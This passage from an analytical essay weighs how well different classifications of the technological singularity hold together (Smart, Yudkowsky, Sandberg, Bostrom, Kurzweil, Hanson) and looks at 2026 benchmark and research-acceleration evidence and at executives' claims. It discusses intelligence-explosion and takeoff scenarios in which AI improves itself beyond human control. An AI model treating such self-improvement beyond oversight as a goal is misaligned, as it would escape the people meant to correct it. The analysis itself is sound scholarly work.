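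Everyday work shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the 80% horizon with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. One estimate for the best models, derived from their scores on other tests, was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Shorter horizons in real work are compatible with any growth law, since real work could lag behind the tests. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is more relevant to the growth law.

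### Percentages and combined scores

Tests with a maximum score of 100% are poor evidence for any growth law. When ARC Prize launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the new model. On the earlier ARC-AGI-2, the best OpenAI model scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

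The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks like an explosion, but it must now stop because scores can't exceed 100%. A rise from 1% to 99.9% in six months multiplies the odds of success by about 100,000, which is nearly 17 doublings. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the odds infinite. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, or odds of a little over two to one.

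Scores from different tests have no obvious common scale, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The research group Epoch tries to solve this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index has no 100% ceiling, but a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

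The index provides the strongest recent sign of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

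dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the public part of the data differently, as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger model could happen once and fade, while a faster slope suggests a lasting change. Both readings are reasonable with so few models on the graph.

Faster progress also supports some claims more than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson thinks the report shows that better models add much more research labour than expected, and that it rules out the view that a chip shortage would prevent even a twofold speed-up, though one could still limit progress later.

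Accelerating change and a software explosion lead to different predictions about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Progress should slow down within a few model generations if it depends mainly on growing computing power, but if better AI researchers can make up for the missing chips, each further gain should take less time than the last.

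## Whether the types are well defined

A strict classification sorts by a single principle, has classes that don't overlap, and places every case in some class. Sorting cars into "red", "electric" and "less than five years old" fails on all three counts. The labels mix colour, power source and age, a new red electric car belongs to every class, and an old blue petrol car belongs to none.

If classes of car overlap, their labels might still help a buyer, but adding up the cars in each class would not give the correct total. Overlapping types of singularity cause a similar problem with evidence, because a fact that refutes a hypothesis under one label may not affect it under another.

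| Scheme | Single principle | No overlap | Covers every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart's six types | Roughly passes: the field each meaning comes from | Fails: a black hole is cosmological, and the formula for it is mathematical | Fails: no class for the turning point of a logistic curve |
| Smart's three nested models | Passes: how much each one assumes | Fails by design: each model includes the next | Fails: no class for the technological singularity |
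| Yudkowsky's three schools | Passes: the main argument | Fails: one person can accept all three core claims | Fails: no class for population models |
| Sandberg's nine meanings | Fails: processes, events and limits on knowledge | Fails: many models have several letters | Comes closest, but has no class for convergence on dense computation |

Yudkowsky correctly calls his schools "logically distinct", but distinct schools can still be compatible, just as a person can be both tall and left-handed. Smart's models are nested, so a hypothesis can fit more than one of them, but this is easy to fix by classifying each hypothesis under the narrowest model it fits.

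Sandberg's meanings are harder to turn into distinct types because they overlap. Of the eighteen models and groups of studies that Sandberg labels, thirteen have more than one letter and nine have three. Self-improving technology (B), complexity disaster (G) and infinite progress (I) never appear without accelerating change (A), so they look more like varieties of it than alternatives to it. Treating each combination of letters as a class would remove the overlap, but it would produce fifteen classes for eighteen entries.

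Bostrom's three claims work better in this respect, because the eight combinations of yes and no can't overlap. But they leave out so much that von Foerster's population curve would get three noes, the same as the view that nothing unusual will happen.

### Writers and models that don't fit

Yudkowsky and Sandberg both list Kurzweil under accelerating change. But within three pages of the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil also describes an intelligence that improves its own hardware and software in an accelerating loop, and an event horizon that is hard for people to see past. He asks how human brains, which perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second, could imagine what a civilization that performs 10⁶⁰ will think and do in 2099.

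Kurzweil even comes close to describing infinite progress. He denies that anything becomes infinite, and estimates that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. But he also speculates that an intelligence able to create and colonize other universes could exceed any finite level, and compares this to a mathematical singularity.

He had divided the types differently three years earlier. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses three definitions from More, a philosopher. One was a wall beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Another was a runaway of superintelligent AI that leaves people behind. The third, which More expected, was a surge, a historically brief passage into a posthuman era, with different people at different stages of it. Kurzweil also favoured the surge, because he thought a wall implied infinite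 change. But More's wall is a limit on what people can understand, which need not involve infinite change, and Kurzweil's own epilogue describes a horizon without an infinity.

Both of the other writers put Smart in the same class as Kurzweil, although Smart and Kurzweil disagree about where intelligence is going. Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips". According to Chou, Smart told his Stanford audience that humanity's destiny appeared to be inner space, not outer space. The shared label fits the acceleration in the developmental type, which Chou's notes describe as a "convergent process of accelerating change", but it omits the convergence, on which Smart's most distinctive predictions depend.

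Vinge combines several meanings of "singularity" in a few lines of *Technological Singularity*. He describes a change that may come "in the blink of an eye", then "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and then a point where people must discard their old models. The first two don't fit together well, because an exponential has no moment of sudden takeoff. Sandberg names Vinge as the proponent of the prediction horizon (E), but doesn't label his section on Vinge's essay with that letter.

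Sandberg's linear takeover is harder to classify because it involves no acceleration. If human intelligence stays at X and machine intelligence is Y = a + bt, machines pass people at t = (X − a)/b without having to improve one another.

Sandberg models why the takeover would still look sudden by making perceived intelligence an exponential function of real intelligence. Suppose machines start at zero and gain 5 points a year, and perceived intelligence doubles with every 5 points. Between years 10 and 20, the real score doubles from 50 to 100, but the perceived score rises about a thousandfold. Someone who relied on impressions would classify this steady growth as accelerating change.

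The linear takeover fits only one of Yudkowsky's schools, the Event Horizon, whose core claim requires minds better than human ones but no feedback. Sandberg labels the takeover D and F, for superintelligence and a phase transition. Strictly speaking, it isn't a singularity hypothesis, because that term requires accelerating change. People who care mainly about what happens to humanity would probably rather relax the definition than exclude the arrival of superhuman machines.

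Hanson built an economic model of much the same event. Machines at first make workers more productive, then replace them as the price of AI falls, and wages fall with that price. The changeover could take only a few years, even though the model doesn't assume that a faster-growing economy speeds up technological progress. Sandberg describes it as essentially an economic version of the linear takeover, but labels it A, which isn't one of the linear takeover's labels. The labels seem to differ because they depend on what one measures, and economic output accelerates in Hanson's model.

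Another of Hanson's models has several singularities. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which seem to match hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth is roughly steady within each period and accelerates mostly in the transitions between them. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. That would be extraordinary, but "singular" is an odd description of it because similar jumps have happened before.

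### Where the strong claims conflict

In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky holds that the core claims of his three schools support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He is roughly right about both, though each core claim only makes the others more likely and doesn't imply them. If technology accelerates, someone is more likely to improve on the human brain by a given date, as the other two schools expect. Better minds would then accelerate technology further and make the future stranger. But technology could accelerate for a century without anyone improving on the brain.

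The strong form of Accelerating Change, which uses smooth curves to date future technologies, conflicts with the strong Event Horizon only in its predictions about the period after superhuman minds arrive. Someone could predict when they will arrive and agree that everything afterwards is unpredictable. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 is compatible with the strong Event Horizon, but his forecast for 2045 isn't, because it specifies how powerful machine intelligence will be after it has passed the human level.

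A smooth curve conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion if it describes a period when people did the research. Suppose computing power doubles every two years until 2045, when machines that work ten times faster than people take over the research. The old curve gives five more doublings by 2055, a 32-fold gain. If the research consists entirely of thinking, the machines would produce fifty doublings in that time, a gain of about 10¹⁵ times. A hyperbola could remove the conflict because it describes runaway feedback but is still smooth, and anyone who knew its equation could date every milestone on it.

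Yudkowsky doesn't work through the remaining pair, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. They conflict if the horizon is absolute, meaning that nobody can predict anything about superhuman minds. The strong Intelligence Explosion predicts that these minds will keep improving themselves until they are orders of magnitude beyond people. An absolute horizon rules out that prediction, since one of the minds might decide to stop.

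The conflict disappears if people can predict some results without predicting particular choices, as a weak chess player can predict losing to Kasparov without predicting his moves. Bostrom (1998) gave another example in *comments on Vinge's Singularity*. If several superintelligences compete, economic reasoning should make some of their behaviour predictable. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because doing so tended to create "a mental block". Two of the three conflicts involve the claim that the horizon is absolute, so weakening that claim removes most of the contradiction.

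### The case against the word

Felten's post for Princeton CITP treats the singularity as a claim about how fast machine intelligence grows. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect doubling times to shrink to zero, and concludes that it could hardly be a true mathematical singularity.

Felten's objection is a good one against anyone who expects infinite machine intelligence, but Sandberg found few such people, if any. Felten also overlooks growth models such as Kremer's, which give a theoretical reason for doubling times to shrink, though not a reason to expect them to reach zero in reality.

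Two readers raised a more important difficulty in the comments, which was that exponential growth may not be part of the singularity's definition. Marcelo Lima understood the singularity as the point where machines surpass people and can build still better machines, at whatever speed. Michael Morehouse thought that neither Good nor Vinge had included exponential growth in his definition. This is true of Good, but Vinge's essay mentions an "exponential runaway". Felten promised to consider other definitions in later posts.

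Sandberg mentions critics who would avoid the term altogether, and cites Tim Tyler's essay *The Singularity is Nonsense*. Tyler argues that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so no part of it is singular. This counts against the "knee of the curve", the point after which growth supposedly becomes explosive, in Kurzweil's exchange with More. The knee's position depends on where the chart ends, because a quantity that doubles every year is at an eighth of its final height three years before the end, whether that is 2030 or 2050.

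Tyler also complains that people who explain the word can't decide between an event horizon, which nobody can see beyond, and a singularity, where a theory breaks down. He doesn't think prediction fails at one point in the future. Small uncertainties grow at different speeds in different systems, so some things are unpredictable after a few seconds and others remain predictable for billions of years.

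In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler calls "singularity" a "moving target" for critics because people keep redefining it. He recommends "revolution" instead, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He accepts Good's "intelligence explosion" as a reasonable idea with a good name, but thinks the explosion has already begun because computers do so much of the work of designing computers.

Some people who take superhuman AI seriously dislike the word "singularity". In Gizmodo's *is it time to give up on the singularity*, the novelist Ramez Naam says that superhuman AI is possible in principle, but objects that a singularity in mathematics is a division by zero. Yudkowsky tells readers to "forget the word" because it has acquired "unsavory connotations" and lost the much narrower meaning it once had. He instead asks whether technology will soon break the upper limit on intelligence that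 has held since humans appeared.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo also objects to the idea. He accepts that computers help make better computers, as they have since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and that growth may look exponential or faster for a time. But physics limits computation to the particles within reach, so all such growth must eventually follow an S-curve, which he does not consider a singularity.

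Szabo says that if the singularity is instead a limit on prediction, the stock market is a continuous singularity. He also doubts that an all-purpose intelligence will exist, because specialised machines would easily beat it in the marketplace.

The S-curve argument is correct, but the height at which the curve levels off matters more than its shape. Yudkowsky's strong Intelligence Explosion also allows for physical limits, and holds only that superintelligence comes before they are reached. The stock market is a poor comparison for an absolute prediction horizon, because investors who can't predict tomorrow's prices can still be fairly confident that companies and shareholders will exist next year, and an absolute horizon would rule out even that prediction.

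Recent evidence weakens Szabo's argument about specialised machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, lists AI contributions to mathematics, virus design and the remote operation of laboratories, and points out that they all rely on the same underlying technology.

### Quantities without an agreed unit

Even a hypothesis that fits neatly into one class may have no definite quantity to measure. Smart leaves information undefined, and Modis's score for a milestone's complexity depends on how soon the next milestone follows.

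The term "intelligence" causes the most trouble. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, define the singularity as AI exceeding human intelligence, which is Sandberg's meaning D. They reject the idea because they think human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, emotion, wisdom and humour. Someone who defines intelligence as only the ability to solve problems could agree that machines lack these qualities and still expect a singularity. The title of one essay they collected calls consciousness "an essential condition for the Singularity", while Wood considers consciousness irrelevant.

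Tyler adds that there is no single human level for machines to pass. People vary widely, and machines are far ahead of them at some tasks and behind at others. Machines beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016. Good's definition avoids the problem by requiring a machine to far surpass people in every intellectual activity, so the date depends on the last activity in which machines reach that level. By that standard, AI could transform most jobs before any machine counted as ultraintelligent.

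The type can also depend on the choice of unit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes a rise in transistor numbers. That growth is exponential when measured in transistors but linear when measured in doublings.

### What loose types are still good for

Sandberg defends models of the singularity because they force people to state their assumptions. Writing down Kurzweil's model of computing, for example, exposed the assumption about spending that keeps its curve finite. Sandberg warns against taking the models too literally, and thinks their predictions may matter less than how their results change when an assumption changes.

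Types can also be clusters, whose members share most of a list of features, though no single feature is essential. Doctors diagnose some illnesses this way, for example when a patient has at least four of six symptoms. Clusters fit how people use the word "singularity", since Sandberg observes that people often combine things that are likely, but not certain, to occur together.

If read strictly, Wood's four-part definition in the Transpolitica chapter excludes an AI takeover that lasts thirty years. It seems more sensible to treat the four features as a cluster, so that such a takeover could count as a near case if it had the other three.

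A cluster is useful only if its features have some reason to occur together. There is a fairly good argument that superhuman machines would speed up technology, and a weaker one that they would make the future unknowable. People may wrongly treat evidence for one feature as evidence for all of them. Yudkowsky complained about this kind of mixture, calling it "Singularity paste".

### Narrower terms

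Takeoff speed is how quickly AI progresses from roughly human ability to superintelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, distinguishes this speed from the process that drives it. A hard takeoff is fast and sudden, but it doesn't require AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce leaps large enough for a hard takeoff. Self-improvement could also begin gradually.

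This is clearer than "singularity", but "slow" can be misleading. Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff that leads to hyperbolic growth, and thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. By "slow" he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took half as long as the last, the takeoff would count as slow, yet output would become infinite after eight years.

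Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't depend on a measure of intelligence or a growth law. But there is no unit for how much the Industrial Revolution changed the world, and people took decades to recognize how large the change was. The term is therefore easier for forecasters to use than for people living through such a change.

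"Software intelligence explosion" is the most exact of these terms. It specifies the feedback loop, and Forethought's model gives a threshold for it. However, researchers define "explosion" in two ways, and Ord's point that software can get cheaper to run without getting smarter applies here too. The narrower terms reduce the overlap between types, but predicting how intelligent the machines will become still requires a measure of intelligence.

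### Who still uses the older word

AISafety.info reports that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Some philosophers still use it, usually to refer to the hypothesis about self-improving AI. In 2026, leaders of AI companies brought the word back into the news.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of the executives who made such claims had defined the word. He considered several definitions, including technology beyond human control, people merging with computers, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and argued that none had been met. He also doubted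 that any single moment would count as the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines have advanced further on some than on others.

In October, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting that "The singularity is here". He called his speech *Inside the Event Horizon* and quoted Vinge on discarding old models. But he thought the most important implication was that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. Because that is a forecast, Clark was using the language of the prediction horizon to make a claim about accelerating change.

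A month later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the world as "not yet in a post-human Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda, but added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman said in December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this puts the singularity in the future, though Altman had put it in the present four months earlier. The two remarks are compatible if "singularity" changed meaning in between. ABC News explains the singularity as the point where technology can improve itself, while Sanders explains it as the point where AI goes beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders adds that it has no agreed measurable threshold, so no measurement could settle whether Altman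 was right either time.
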